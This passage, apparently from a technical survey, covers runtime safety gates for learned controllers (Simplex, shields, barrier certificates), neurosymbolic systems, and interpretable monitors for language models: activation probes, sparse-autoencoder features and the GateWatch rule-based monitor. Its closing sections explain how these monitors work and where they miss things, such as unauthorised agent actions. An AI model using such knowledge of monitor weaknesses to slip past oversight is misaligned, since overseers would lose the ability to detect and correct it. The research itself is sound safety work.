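A gate could also achieve perfect safety by rejecting every new plan, which would make the policy useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about when the policy keeps full control. The policy's actions must always leave a safe plan available, the fallback must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the gate must accept every safe plan. Real components will often fall short of these conditions, which reduces performance but not safety. With four aircraft, the gate intervened less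 than the collision-avoidance networks did on their own. The networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the gate let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their intended routes.

Musau and colleagues left out both the proof and the stored plan, and their results show what can go wrong. They used one-tenth-scale race cars and ran most of their collision tests in simulation. One of the controllers was a neural network that steered from camera images. Twenty times a second, the gate computed every position the car could reach over the next second if it kept its proposed action. If any of these overlapped a wall, an obstacle or another car's predicted path, a cautious fallback took over.

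Each setting had five runs. At the highest speed and in the heavier traffic, the camera network crashed in all five runs without the gate and in none with the gate. In lighter traffic with obstacles, it still crashed in four of the five runs with the gate. A different controller, which steered towards the widest gap, had no collisions at the lowest speed in lighter traffic, but it crashed in every run when the gate and fallback were added. In that setting the gate classified only about 17% of the controller's actions as safe, so the fallback probably did most of the driving.

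Musau and colleagues were studying the switching rule and deliberately used an unverified fallback. Their gate checked whether the policy's action was dangerous, but not whether the fallback could do better. The Black-Box gate checks the whole recovery before discarding the old plan. In later tests, Musau and colleagues eliminated the collisions by looking further ahead, but this meant using the fallback much more.

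### A proven trigger may not be readable

A driver can remember the 42.8-metre rule, but proofs for more complicated machines often produce triggers that nobody could apply by hand. Damare and colleagues studied a *microgrid*, a small electricity network that can run apart from the main grid. A neural network controlled its solar panels' voltage, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts.

Their trigger uses a *barrier certificate*, a function $h$ of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state. Its rate of change meets a condition that prevents $h$ from going from positive to negative while the fallback has control. The gate estimates $h$ after the policy's next action, subtracts the largest possible error in the estimate, and switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the system is too close to its operating limits for the estimate to be reliable.

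This rule worked well in simulation. When a dummy controller kept raising the voltage, the gate switched on average about three steps, or nine milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the limit, so it did not interfere much earlier than necessary. The researchers then searched from 100,000 starting states and found 19 inputs, across three configurations of the grid, that led to unsafe voltages when the neural network ran alone. None did when the gate was active. In ordinary runs the network brought the voltage to its target faster than the fallback and never set off the gate.

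But the barrier certificates for the three configurations were polynomials with 41, 67 and 92 terms. An operator could understand that the trigger is meant to switch while the fallback can still keep the voltage within limits, yet couldn't tell from the readings whether the trigger was about to switch. It would therefore fail the strict standard of interpretability.

Readability and assurance are therefore separate properties of a gate. The insulin threshold of 180 mg/dL is easy to read but guarantees nothing about the dose. The barrier certificate supports a proof, even though it is nearly unreadable. The braking rule is readable and also provides assurance, because the physics of stopping a car is simple.

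### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off after a switch until someone turned it on again. This is safe, but it needlessly keeps the advanced controller off when the danger lasted only half a second. Phan and colleagues added a rule for returning control. The rule does not affect the proof, because the gate keeps checking after control returns, but a poor rule could make the system keep switching back and forth.

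A simulated rover crossing a field of obstacles used two thresholds for switching between the network and the fallback. At the rover's top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would leave the rover less than 0.41 metres from the nearest obstacle. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

The network can also learn while the fallback is in control. During that time, it keeps proposing actions that the rover does not carry out. A simulation predicts the result of each one, and the training heavily penalises any that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. Phan and colleagues ran 10,000 journeys, and the fallback had to take over in 456 of them. They then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 of these journeys and reached its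 target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 and reached its target in 970. For the artificial pancreas, they had deliberately given the network too little training at first. It proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

Relying on trials for assurance is a serious problem when a network changes in use, because a trial of last month's version may not apply to this month's. The Simplex proof still holds because it doesn't depend on which version of the network is running.

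*Shielding* applies a related idea to reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) describes how to automatically construct an action check, called a shield, from a simplified model of the environment and a formal safety rule, such as that a water tank must never overflow or run dry. The method treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds the states from which some safe response will always exist, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that stay within this set, which plays the same role as the recoverable region. One type of shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, and another replaces the policy's choice if it is unsafe. In both cases the policy continues to act at the next step, whereas a Simplex gate hands control to another controller for a while.

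The original method needs a finite number of states and actions, so engineers must simplify a continuous system before using it. Later researchers extended shields to environments with random events, where the guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. Others add a layer that changes an unsafe action just enough to make it safe. Phan and colleagues point out that one such layer has no formal guarantee because it relies on an approximation learned from data.

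Training behind a shield can also leave the policy dangerous. Phan and colleagues tested this on a standard control problem, balancing an upright pendulum. In one version, they replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained the network on the replacement. After a million training steps, the network proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. A network that was penalized for its own unrecoverable proposals made none. The first network never learned that its proposals were bad because the shield kept their consequences out of its training. Its safety during training came entirely from the shield and would be lost if the shield were removed.

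### When the assumptions fail

The braking example assumed brakes that deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road they might deliver only 4 m/s², and the car would need 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the gate still triggered at 42.8 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 27 km/h, even with its software working as designed. Engineers could assume 4 m/s² from the start, which raises the threshold to 53 metres, but the car would then brake unnecessarily early on dry roads.

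In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an inaccurate model on a delivery robot. The robot had to stay within one metre of its planned path. The researchers repeatedly introduced a fault into its main controller, and the gate had to detect the danger and switch to a verified fallback. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, looking 0.05 seconds ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of its path in all 4,000 runs. They then repeated the test in a more detailed simulation with wheel slip and noisy sensors, and on the physical robot.

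| How far the gate looks ahead | Largest deviation on a circular path, detailed simulation | Largest deviation on circular paths, physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

With the setting that the proof supported, the real robot strayed more than 11 metres. A half-second lookahead kept it within the limit in the detailed simulation but not always in reality, and only a 0.75-second lookahead worked in every physical test. The researchers found that margin by experiment, so the robot's safety depends partly on test results and shares their limits. In a final trial, run only three times, a neural network was the main controller and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path with a 0.6-second lookahead.

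Engineers can build known errors into the rule. If a sensor may overstate the gap by up to a metre, they add a metre to the threshold. But larger allowances make the gate more cautious, and Musau and colleagues measured how much this reduced the camera network's share of the driving. When the car had to estimate its own position and the gate assumed no error in the model's parameters, the network drove about 77% of the time. When the gate allowed for errors of 45%, the network drove less than 2% of the time, which left little reason to have it.

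Adding a margin doesn't help with an obstacle that the sensor misses completely, because the gate has no gap to compare with its threshold. The proof also depends on how other road users behave. Musau and colleagues assumed that other cars would keep their speed and direction for the next second. If one suddenly swerves across the road, the controlled car may end up in a state from which no action avoids a crash. The proof applies only to recoverable states, so the gate can then work correctly and still fail to prevent a crash.

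Stopping is a natural fallback for ground vehicles, but it isn't safe everywhere. Moving out of traffic can also be dangerous, as when a robotaxi's response to a crash did further harm. A fallback may also depend on other parts of the system. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a rover that must never run out of power. When its battery is low, the planning fallback sends it back to the last charging station. This works only if the return trip uses no more energy than the outward trip, and only the navigation fallback guarantees that. If the planning gate switches alone, the rover could run out of power on the way, so the two gates have to switch together. A person reading each trigger separately might see nothing wrong with either.

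### Systems built on foundation models

*Foundation models*, such as those behind chatbots, are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Robots and vehicles increasingly use them to interpret images and plan. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Simplex architecture as the last layer of protection for such systems. The foundation model would help choose what the machine does only while a monitor found that the conditions for safe operation still held. Otherwise, a verified controller would take over to brake, hover or abort the mission. As an existing step in this direction, the paper cites RusTReach, which combines real-time reachability with a learned navigation policy and symbolic planning.

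A larger policy does not make the proof harder. A 42.8-metre braking rule would work as well around a foundation model as around a small network, provided that a separate sensor such as radar measured the gap. The difficulty begins when the gate needs information that only a learned model can supply. For example, a rule that a drone must not land near people requires something to recognise people. If the opaque foundation model does this, it becomes part of the gate, and if it misses someone, the gate correctly applies its rule to a false description of the scene.

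Zheng and colleagues recognize this problem and want learned components to pass on explicit descriptions of objects and their positions, with the uncertainty of each, so that engineers can test and partly verify the connection. They warn that a correctly formatted description can still invalidate the reasoning that follows. Tests can help engineers decide how much uncertainty should cause a switch, but Zheng and colleagues state that a threshold chosen this way is not a formal guarantee. Their paper is a research agenda, and much of what they call for does not yet exist.

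The approach is harder still to apply to software agents that send messages or change files. No equations of motion predict when a customer's records will leak, and no fallback can undo an email after someone has read it. Rule checks on language-model agents therefore usually have to judge each action without a proven recoverable region to rely on.

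## What do systems that combine rules and neural networks make readable?

Many designers who cannot prove that a system is safe still write part of it as rules and use a neural network for the rest. Researchers call such systems *neurosymbolic* because they combine neural networks with symbols people can read, such as logical conditions, plans and programs. The rules may cover a single wake-up condition or nearly everything the system does, so the label is a poor guide to how much of the behaviour a person can follow.

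### Waking an agent on a power grid

Electricity networks provide the clearest example. A transmission line that carries too much current overheats and sags. If it disconnects, its power flows through the remaining lines and may overload them, so one failure can grow into a blackout. Operators can relieve a heavily loaded line by disconnecting or reconnecting lines, or by splitting a substation so that the lines meeting there no longer all join at one point. Switching costs almost nothing compared with paying power stations to change their output, but the number of possible combinations is enormous. In 2019 the French grid operator RTE started a series of contests to test whether reinforcement learning could choose among them.

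*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys the agents that came out of these contests and later research. Many have an activating gate, a rule that runs every five minutes of simulated time. The rule finds the most heavily loaded line and divides its current by the maximum the line can safely carry. A neural network chooses how to switch the grid only if the result is above a threshold.

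An entry in the 2019 contest introduced the threshold as a "warning flag". Interfering with a healthy grid tends to make it less stable, and an agent that is activated only when the grid is in trouble doesn't have to learn to leave a healthy one alone. Designers adopted the rule because it improved training, and its readability was a by-product.

The thresholds in the survey range from 0.6, where the agent becomes active when the busiest line reaches 60% of its limit, to 1.0, where it waits for an overload. The average is about 0.93, and there is "no golden rule" for choosing a threshold, according to the survey. The same threshold can also mean different things, because some agents compare it with the current loading and others with a forecast of the loading five minutes later if nobody acts.

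The neural network becomes inactive again when the loading drops, but the substations it has split stay split. Some designers therefore add a second readable rule, which returns the grid to its standard layout once the loading on the busiest line falls below a limit set between 0.8 and 0.95.

The trigger shows an operator which line activated the agent and how heavily loaded that line was, but not why the neural network then split a particular substation.

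### Moving the threshold

A threshold is easy to change, but the grid experiments suggest that it is much harder to predict how the change will affect the system's behaviour.

Van der Sar and colleagues trained agents on a simulated grid with 14 substations, with five training runs at each of four thresholds. They then tested every agent at all four thresholds. The table gives the average share of time steps for which the agents kept the grid running. Without any intervention, the grid runs for 20.9% of time steps.

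| Threshold in training | Woken at 0.80 | Woken at 0.90 | Woken at 0.95 | Woken at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 45.0% | 74.7% | 78.6% | 75.6% |
| 0.90 | 26.8% | 68.4% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| 0.95 | 19.1% | 66.7% | 87.3% | 95.8% |
| 0.99 | 17.8% | 58.0% | 87.3% | 97.1% |

An operator who lowers the threshold out of caution, so that the agent steps in earlier, can make the results worse. For the agents trained with a threshold of 0.99, lowering it to 0.80 cut survival from 97.1% to 17.8%, which is worse than doing nothing, although the networks had not changed. The likely reason is that they had trained only on grids with a line above 99% of its limit, and at the lower threshold they had to act on grids unlike any in their training. They also used about 47 different substation configurations at the lower threshold, compared with 14 at the higher one.

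Training at the lower threshold helped only partly. Agents that trained and operated at 0.80 survived 45% of the time, and extra training did not close the gap. An agent that activates early also has to learn when not to act. Van der Sar and colleagues recommend thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99, and expect worse results above 1.0, where lines could fail before the agent acts.

The threshold therefore determines which situations the network learns from as well as when it has control. Changing the threshold can change both the probability that the trigger fires and the average harm when it does, which are both terms in the formula for expected harm, so a test at one threshold gives little assurance about another.

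These figures come from one small simulated grid. In a harder version, where a simulated opponent disconnected lines, no learned agent finished an episode at any threshold. The best group kept the grid running only 7% of the time.

### A robot with a readable plan

*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses rules for more than activating the neural network. It controls a robot arm with a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Before the arm moves, a fixed grammar splits the instruction into steps. If someone asks the robot to put a black bowl in a drawer and close it, the plan is to pick up the bowl, place it in the drawer and close the drawer. The network receives both the full instruction and the current step.

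The robot moves on to the next step only when three conditions hold:

$$\text{advance} = (d \ge 2) \wedge \Gamma \wedge (p > \tfrac{1}{2})$$

Here $d$ counts the decisions since the last change of step, $\Gamma$ is a rule about the gripper, and $p$ is a small neural classifier's estimate of the probability that the step is complete. For picking up, $\Gamma$ requires a command to close the gripper and something holding its fingers apart. For placing, the gripper must have held something and then opened. Steps that open, close or push something have no gripper rule, so their test depends on the classifier and the minimum time.

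Zhu and colleagues trained NS-VLA on five demonstrations per task and compared it with VLA-Adapter, the network it builds on. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, NS-VLA succeeded 76.5% of the time and VLA-Adapter 71.2%. On a real robot arm, NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and VLA-Adapter in 40. This lead was 20 percentage points both for simple picking and for picking and placing, so the plan may not explain all of the improvement.

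The largest gap in simulation was on tasks with several steps, where NS-VLA scored 42.0% and VLA-Adapter 29.3%, but much of this comes from one failed training run. VLA-Adapter's 29.3% is the average of three runs, which scored 0%, 42.5% and 45.5%, so the two that worked did at least as well as NS-VLA. The failed run also explains NS-VLA's overall lead on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting, camera angle or wording of the same tasks. On the 900 variants that did not involve that run, VLA-Adapter solved 545 and NS-VLA 542. On the multi-step variants, NS-VLA still did better than a VLA-Adapter run that had worked, solving 47.1% against 31.2%. So the plan probably does help with long tasks, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

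The gripper rule improved the accuracy of the log much more than the success rate. Zhu and colleagues checked whether the robot had finished a step when the system moved on, or finished it soon afterwards. It had in 68.2% of step changes with the rule and 23.2% without it. The success rate was 40.6% with the rule and 39.0% without. Even with the rule, almost a third of the step changes in a readable log were false or much too early.

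Some failures would be obvious from the log. If the robot can't grasp the bowl, it stays on the first step. If the grammar parses the instruction incorrectly, an operator can see the wrong plan before the arm moves.

Other failures would be hard or impossible to see. If the robot picks up the wrong bowl, the gripper rule is still satisfied, because any object can hold the fingers apart. If the bowl slips out on the way to the drawer, the gripper has held something and may now be open, so only the neural classifier can detect the mistake. If the arm knocks over a glass, the log wouldn't record it. The plan also never goes back a step, so a step the system left too early doesn't reappear.

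The plan can even omit an action the robot takes. In one test, a reworded instruction asked the robot to place the bowl and make sure the drawer was closed. The grammar produced only steps for picking up and placing the bowl. The robot completed the task anyway, presumably because the network still had the full instruction. An operator relying on the plan would have expected the drawer to be left open.

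### Three places for the same rule

Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026), in *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, tested whether it matters where a rule sits. They used *preconditions*, which are facts that must hold before an action is legal. For a robot arm picking up a block, the rule is

$$\text{grasp is legal} = \text{fingers open} \wedge \neg\,\text{holding} \wedge \text{block reached}$$

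The first option is an output filter, which blocks illegal actions. Engineers train the network without the rule and apply the rule only when the system is in use. The filter can also act by itself when only one action, such as grasping, is legal and the network has not proposed it.

The second option restricts the network's action set from the start of training. The rule determines when the system grasps, drops or opens something, and the network learns only to move to places where those actions become legal.

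The third option trains a network to imitate the rule's answers. The network's inputs are the facts in the rule, such as whether the fingers are open. After training, the system no longer uses the rule.

Oswald and colleagues compared the options in three settings: a maze with a hidden key and a locked door, a simulated robot arm, and taxi routing on a map of Astoria, New York. The taxi test did not include a version without the rule, because the network handled only the driving.

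| Where the rule sits | Maze: success | Robot arm: training steps to reach about 97% success | Taxi: success on new trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.8% | about 250,000 | not tested |
| Output filter | 90.0% | no faster | 70.8% |
| Restricted action set | 98.2% | about 100,000 | 68.4% |
| Learned input | 93.8% | about 100,000 | 64.0% |

The filter's gain in the maze is small compared with the reported variation of six to eight percentage points. The restricted action set did best there, and its results varied by only 0.3 points. In the taxi test, the learned version came last despite having six times as much training.

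The restricted action set also makes more of the behaviour readable than the grid threshold does. An engineer can trace every grasp and opened door to the facts that allowed it, and only the movement between these actions remains opaque.

The learned version can still take illegal actions because its training rewards agreement with the rule but doesn't enforce it. Training adjusts the network's score for each action until legal actions usually score highest, but no step sets an illegal action's score to zero. The system takes the action with the highest score, even if that action is illegal. An illegal action is most likely to score highest in situations that were rare in training. Oswald and colleagues warn that the learned copy can drift from the true rule, but they do not report how often it took an illegal action.

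Rudin objects to explanations that only approximate a model. Her objection also applies here, where the network approximates a simple rule. An inspector who read the rule would know exactly what the engineers had tried to teach the network, but only roughly what the network does.

The filter and the restricted action set prevent illegal actions as long as the rule is right and the facts fed into it are true. The simulation supplied exact facts, but a real robot might have to judge "block reached" from a camera image.

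### Conditions written in plain language

A rule can look readable even when a neural network decides whether its condition holds. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, turn recurring office tasks into short programs. An AI agent does a task once, and another model converts its actions into code that the computer can run again without planning everything afresh. One program, which turns the background of every slide in a presentation blue, contains a line like this:

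`if not stateSatisfies("slide is solid blue")`

Anyone can follow this sentence, but the program sends the words and a picture of the screen to a neural model, which answers yes or no using an opaque rule. If the slide has a blue gradient, or a pop-up window covers half of it, nobody can work out the model's answer from the text. By contrast, two engineers who calculate whether a power line is above 95% of its limit will get the same result.

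Suh and colleagues tested a similar check, though they did not separately measure how often these conditions were wrong. Before each action that changes something, a model evaluates whether the action should run now, and the system blocks it if the probability of "no" is at least 0.78. They ran correct programs from unexpected starting points, such as a screen with a dialog box in the way, which produced 24 actions that the check should have blocked.

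The check wrongly passed 17 of the 24 with one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and six with another, Qwen3.8-27B. The second model also interrupted programs that were working properly more often, in 9.4% to 25.0% of correct runs, compared with at most 8.4% for the first. The gate therefore behaved very differently with the two models, even though the instructions and the threshold of 0.78, which a person can read, were the same for both.

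The programs are still useful. Using GPT-5.6 Terra, they succeeded in all three attempts on 50.4% of 361 computer tasks, compared with 34.6% for an agent that planned every step anew, and each run cost far less. On a set of much longer tasks, they did worse than the agent, succeeding in all three attempts on 16.8% of tasks compared with its 22.4%. The programs for these longer tasks averaged 970 lines, so few people could follow them in reasonable time even if every condition were ordinary code.

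An auditor should therefore read each condition and find out what evaluates it. A comparison of two measured numbers is readable to the extent that the measurements are sound. If a neural model evaluates the condition, the condition needs the same kind of testing as an opaque policy.

### Making the policy readable too

A readable policy would explain how the system acts as well as when it intervenes. Van der Sar and colleagues tested such a policy in their grid research, a "greedy" agent that activates at the same kind of threshold, simulates every available switching action one step ahead, and picks the one that leaves the busiest line least loaded. An operator can state that rule in a sentence and check any decision by rerunning the simulation.

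On the grid with 14 substations, the greedy agent kept the power on 100% of the time, compared with 87% for the standard neural agent and 97% for the best group in the threshold experiments. The greedy agent took about 370 milliseconds per decision and the neural network took two, but this difference hardly matters when decisions are five minutes apart.

It matters more on larger grids. The small grid had 133 actions to simulate, while *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) studied a larger grid with 66,918. Simulating all of them would take about three minutes at the same speed per action, and longer in practice because larger grids are slower to simulate.

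Lehna and colleagues started from a rule-based agent that avoids this by considering only a shortlist of actions that have often helped before. They added a preference for actions that would keep the grid stable even if one more line failed, and a rule for returning to the standard layout in calm periods. These changes improved the agent's performance by up to 27%, and it then did about as well as the learned agent. The learned agent was still faster, but there is little reason to accept an opaque policy for this task when there is time to run the simulations.

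Walking robots are a harder test because they must continually adjust several motors at once. In *SMOSE*, Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues built a fully readable controller from eight simple formulas. Each formula multiplies the robot's measurements by fixed weights and adds the results to set the motors. A ninth set of weights scores the eight formulas at every moment, and the highest-scoring formula controls the robot, so both the gate and the policy are readable. The table compares the controller's average reward with that of the largest neural network in the study.

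| Simulated task | SMOSE | Large neural network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 4,224 | 4,358 | 3% lower |
| One-legged hopper | 2,816 | 2,636 | 7% higher |
| Four-legged "ant" | 3,245 | 5,255 | 38% lower |
| Running "half-cheetah" | 7,310 | 11,810 | 38% lower |
| Swimmer | 45.4 | 68.6 | 34% lower |
| Reaching arm | −5.5 | −3.8 | 1.7 points lower |

Jagtap expects readable policies to lose performance in sequential control. The ant and half-cheetah results fit this, but the walker result does not, because the gap there is well within the variation between results. The hopper result is less favourable than it looks, because a smaller neural network scored 3,224. On the swimmer, readable programs from earlier research scored about 280, three times as much as the best neural network in the comparison, which goes against Jagtap's expectation. SMOSE's low score on that task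 is therefore stronger evidence against SMOSE than against readable policies in general.

A formula can also be readable without being easy to understand. For the walker, SMOSE uses 360 weights in each decision, too many to meet Lipton's strict standard. The reaching arm is simpler because most of its formulas depend on only a few measurements. But Vincze and colleagues found that some of these formulas push the arm away from its target. They could read one such formula exactly but had to guess its purpose, suggesting that it "likely builds momentum" for the next movement.

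Neural DNF-MT, a method that Baugh, Dickens and Russo published in 2025, trains a neural network that can be converted into a logic program. People can read the program, edit it and load it back into the network. The method reportedly performs about as well as comparable opaque methods, although it was tested on fairly small tasks.

In some of these tasks, then, a readable policy loses so little reward that the split is unnecessary, but in others it loses too much. Avoiding a 3% loss would rarely justify an opaque controller, while avoiding a 38% loss might. The choice also depends on what the lost reward represents. The half-cheetah earns most of its reward by running fast, but a hospital or a grid operator might accept a slower system if staff could check its decisions. None of these studies measured that trade-off in a real deployment.

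## Can we read the monitors that watch language models?

A gate on a power grid can compare a measured current with a limit, but no instrument can directly measure whether a chatbot user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Companies that run language models therefore use *monitors*, components that check a system's inputs, internal state, reasoning or outputs and flag possible problems. A gate can then refuse the request, run a stronger check or send the conversation to a person. Many monitors are themselves learned models, so the trigger may be as hard to interpret as the policy being monitored.

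### How an activation probe works

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model from Google, has 42 layers and computes 3,584 numbers per token at each layer.

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

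$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, and the probe raises a flag if the score is above a threshold. Engineers train the probe by running the language model on labelled examples, such as spam and ordinary messages, and adjusting the probe's weights, but not the language model's, until the scores fit the labels.

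Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the language model already computes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

An engineer could print all the weights of a linear probe and learn very little from them, because each weight multiplies a single activation in the language model, which rarely corresponds to anything people have a word for. The weights in SMOSE, the readable robot controller, are easier to interpret because they multiply physical measurements of the robot.

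### From activations to named features

A *sparse autoencoder* re-expresses the activations in units that people can often name. Its encoder turns the list of activations into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from those few features. In slightly simplified form, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

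where $x$ is the original list, $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt one and $f_i$ the strength of feature $i$. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalises the use of many features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, each one tends to stand for something fairly specific.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The researchers worked out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. One feature responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although they trained the autoencoder only on text. When the researchers changed a feature's strength, the model's output often changed in a way that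 fitted the feature's name. This is good evidence that such features influence the model's behaviour and don't just represent its input.

However, the translation is incomplete. The features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained, and Templeton and colleagues say they have no rigorous way to check whether features faithfully capture the model's computation. They found features for deception and power-seeking but warn against reading much into this, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. For example, a deception feature could be active because the model is summarising a spy novel. A flag based on that feature would correctly identify the subject of the text but would not show whether the model was being honest.

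### A monitor with a rule that people can read

Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, use these features to build monitors whose entire decision rule fits on a few lines. They treat each feature as either firing or not firing on a token, and record three facts about it for each text: whether it fires on the last token, whether it fires anywhere, and whether it fires at least twice. With 42 layers and about 16,000 features in each, there are roughly two million such facts. GateWatch ranks them by how differently they occur in the two classes it has to separate. For a spam monitor the ranking score is

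$$r = |P(\text{fact holds} \mid \text{spam}) - P(\text{fact holds} \mid \text{not spam})|$$

so a fact that holds for 60% of spam and 5% of other messages scores 0.55.

GateWatch keeps only the highest-ranked facts and combines them with logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT. It builds candidate rules in three ways. One method simplifies an ordinary trained classifier with chip-design software, another searches through possible formulas, and the third trains a small network of logical operations. GateWatch then picks the candidate that does best on examples held back from the first stage.

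Spanioli and David illustrate the result with a spam monitor that checks whether a feature for promotional offers fires anywhere in the message and whether a feature for personal address fires on the last token. In "Get your free prize", the offer feature fires on "free" and "prize". The address feature fires on "your", but not on the last token, so only the first condition holds. The monitor looks up this combination in a four-row table and flags the message. "Thanks, John" ends with a name, which leads to a different row, and the monitor lets it through. Anyone who knows these two facts about a message can work out the decision in seconds, which meets Lipton's strict standard for an interpretable rule.

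The rules GateWatch built from real data are just as short but harder to understand. One rule sends a company's support ticket to human resources rather than IT if either of two features fires on the ticket's last token. It sorts 72.7% of tickets correctly. Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of features, describes one of the two as "instances of employment discrimination and related legal terms". That is a plausible feature for the rule to use, but nobody can tell from the description whether it would fire on a complaint about a missing payslip, which also belongs with human resources.

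### What the readable rule costs

Spanioli and David tested GateWatch on 24 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B. Rules with at most five operations used 3.8 features on average. In the table, the "full feature probe" could use all 16,384 features of one layer. The "best activation probe" is the best of five conventional probes for each task.

| Monitor | What it could use | Mean accuracy | Readable rule? |
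|---|---|---|---|
| GateWatch | All 42 layers, every token | 80.49% | Yes |
| GateWatch, restricted | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% | Yes |
| Full feature probe | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% | No |
| Best activation probe | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% | No |

Making a monitor readable appears to reduce its performance more than the first and third rows suggest. In those rows, GateWatch trails the full feature probe by 1.17 percentage points, a difference that could be chance, and matches or beats it on 10 of the 24 tasks, but GateWatch could use far more of the model. With the same access as the other probes, it falls 7.64 points behind the full feature probe.

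The loss of accuracy probably comes from the restriction to about four features, not from the logical form. When Spanioli and David gave the features GateWatch had chosen to four conventional classifiers, including a neural network, their accuracy was almost identical to that of the logical rules, between 80.39% and 80.61%. The fairest comparison would be with an unreadable probe that could select its own inputs from every layer and token. They did not run that comparison, so we still don't know how much accuracy is lost by making the monitor readable. The loss may well be more than the 3.35 points between the first and last rows of the table.

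The average also combines opposite results on two kinds of task. On 13 tasks where the answer depends on which concepts appear in a text, such as detecting spam, sentiment or clickbait, GateWatch beat the full feature probe by 2.57 points on average. On 11 tasks that depend on how things in the text relate to each other, such as whether two questions ask the same thing, it was 5.58 points worse. "The nurse overruled the doctor" and "the doctor overruled the nurse" contain the same concepts, so a rule that records only which concepts are present has trouble telling them apart.

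A rule with very few inputs may also lack the information it needs. If two texts with opposite correct answers produce the same facts, no rule that uses only those facts can get both right. In a task about sadness in tweets, this happened to 95% of examples when GateWatch kept eight facts and to 0.2% when it kept 128. But few people could follow a rule that used 128 facts.

This weakness matters for the oversight of AI agents. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes unauthorised actions among the things that monitoring should detect. Whether an action is unauthorised depends on how it relates to the user's instructions. Deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it and may be a disaster otherwise, but the concepts of deletion and folders are present in both cases. GateWatch's better results on spam are therefore a poor guide to how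 well it would detect unauthorised actions. Spanioli and David also acknowledge that they tested it on fixed benchmarks and not on live agents.

### How someone could misread an exact rule

GateWatch's logic is exact, but Spanioli and David warn that the machine-written descriptions of its inputs are sometimes vague and occasionally wrong. GateWatch attaches these descriptions after it has built the rule, so replacing one would not change which texts the feature fires on or any decision. In Suh's office programs, by contrast, a neural model receives the words "slide is solid blue" and tries to apply them.

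Some of the descriptions look unrelated to the task. One GateWatch rule judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and gets 80% of sentences right. Neuronpedia connects two of the rule's features with financial and scientific results and with legal terms. Another rule, which judges whether a sentence answers a question, uses features described as covering intellectual property, activism and emergencies. This could happen for at least two reasons. The rule may rely on a coincidence in the data, for example if the grammatical sentences came from more formal writing. Or the description may be wrong, and the feature may respond to something relevant that nobody has identified. An auditor would want to fix the rule in the first case and the description in the second, but can't tell from the rule which case it is.

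An odd name can still be a useful warning. Spanioli and David report that reading the rules revealed shortcuts in the datasets that would be hard to spot in a conventional probe. Rudin claims the same benefit for interpretable models. But GateWatch hasn't been tested with people, so nobody has measured whether practitioners understand or use these rules any better than a list of the largest weights in an ordinary linear probe.

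### The probes that companies use

Two large AI companies have published accounts of probes they built for their own products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, its main language model. If a probe's score for a prompt is above a threshold, the system can take a protective step before it answers.

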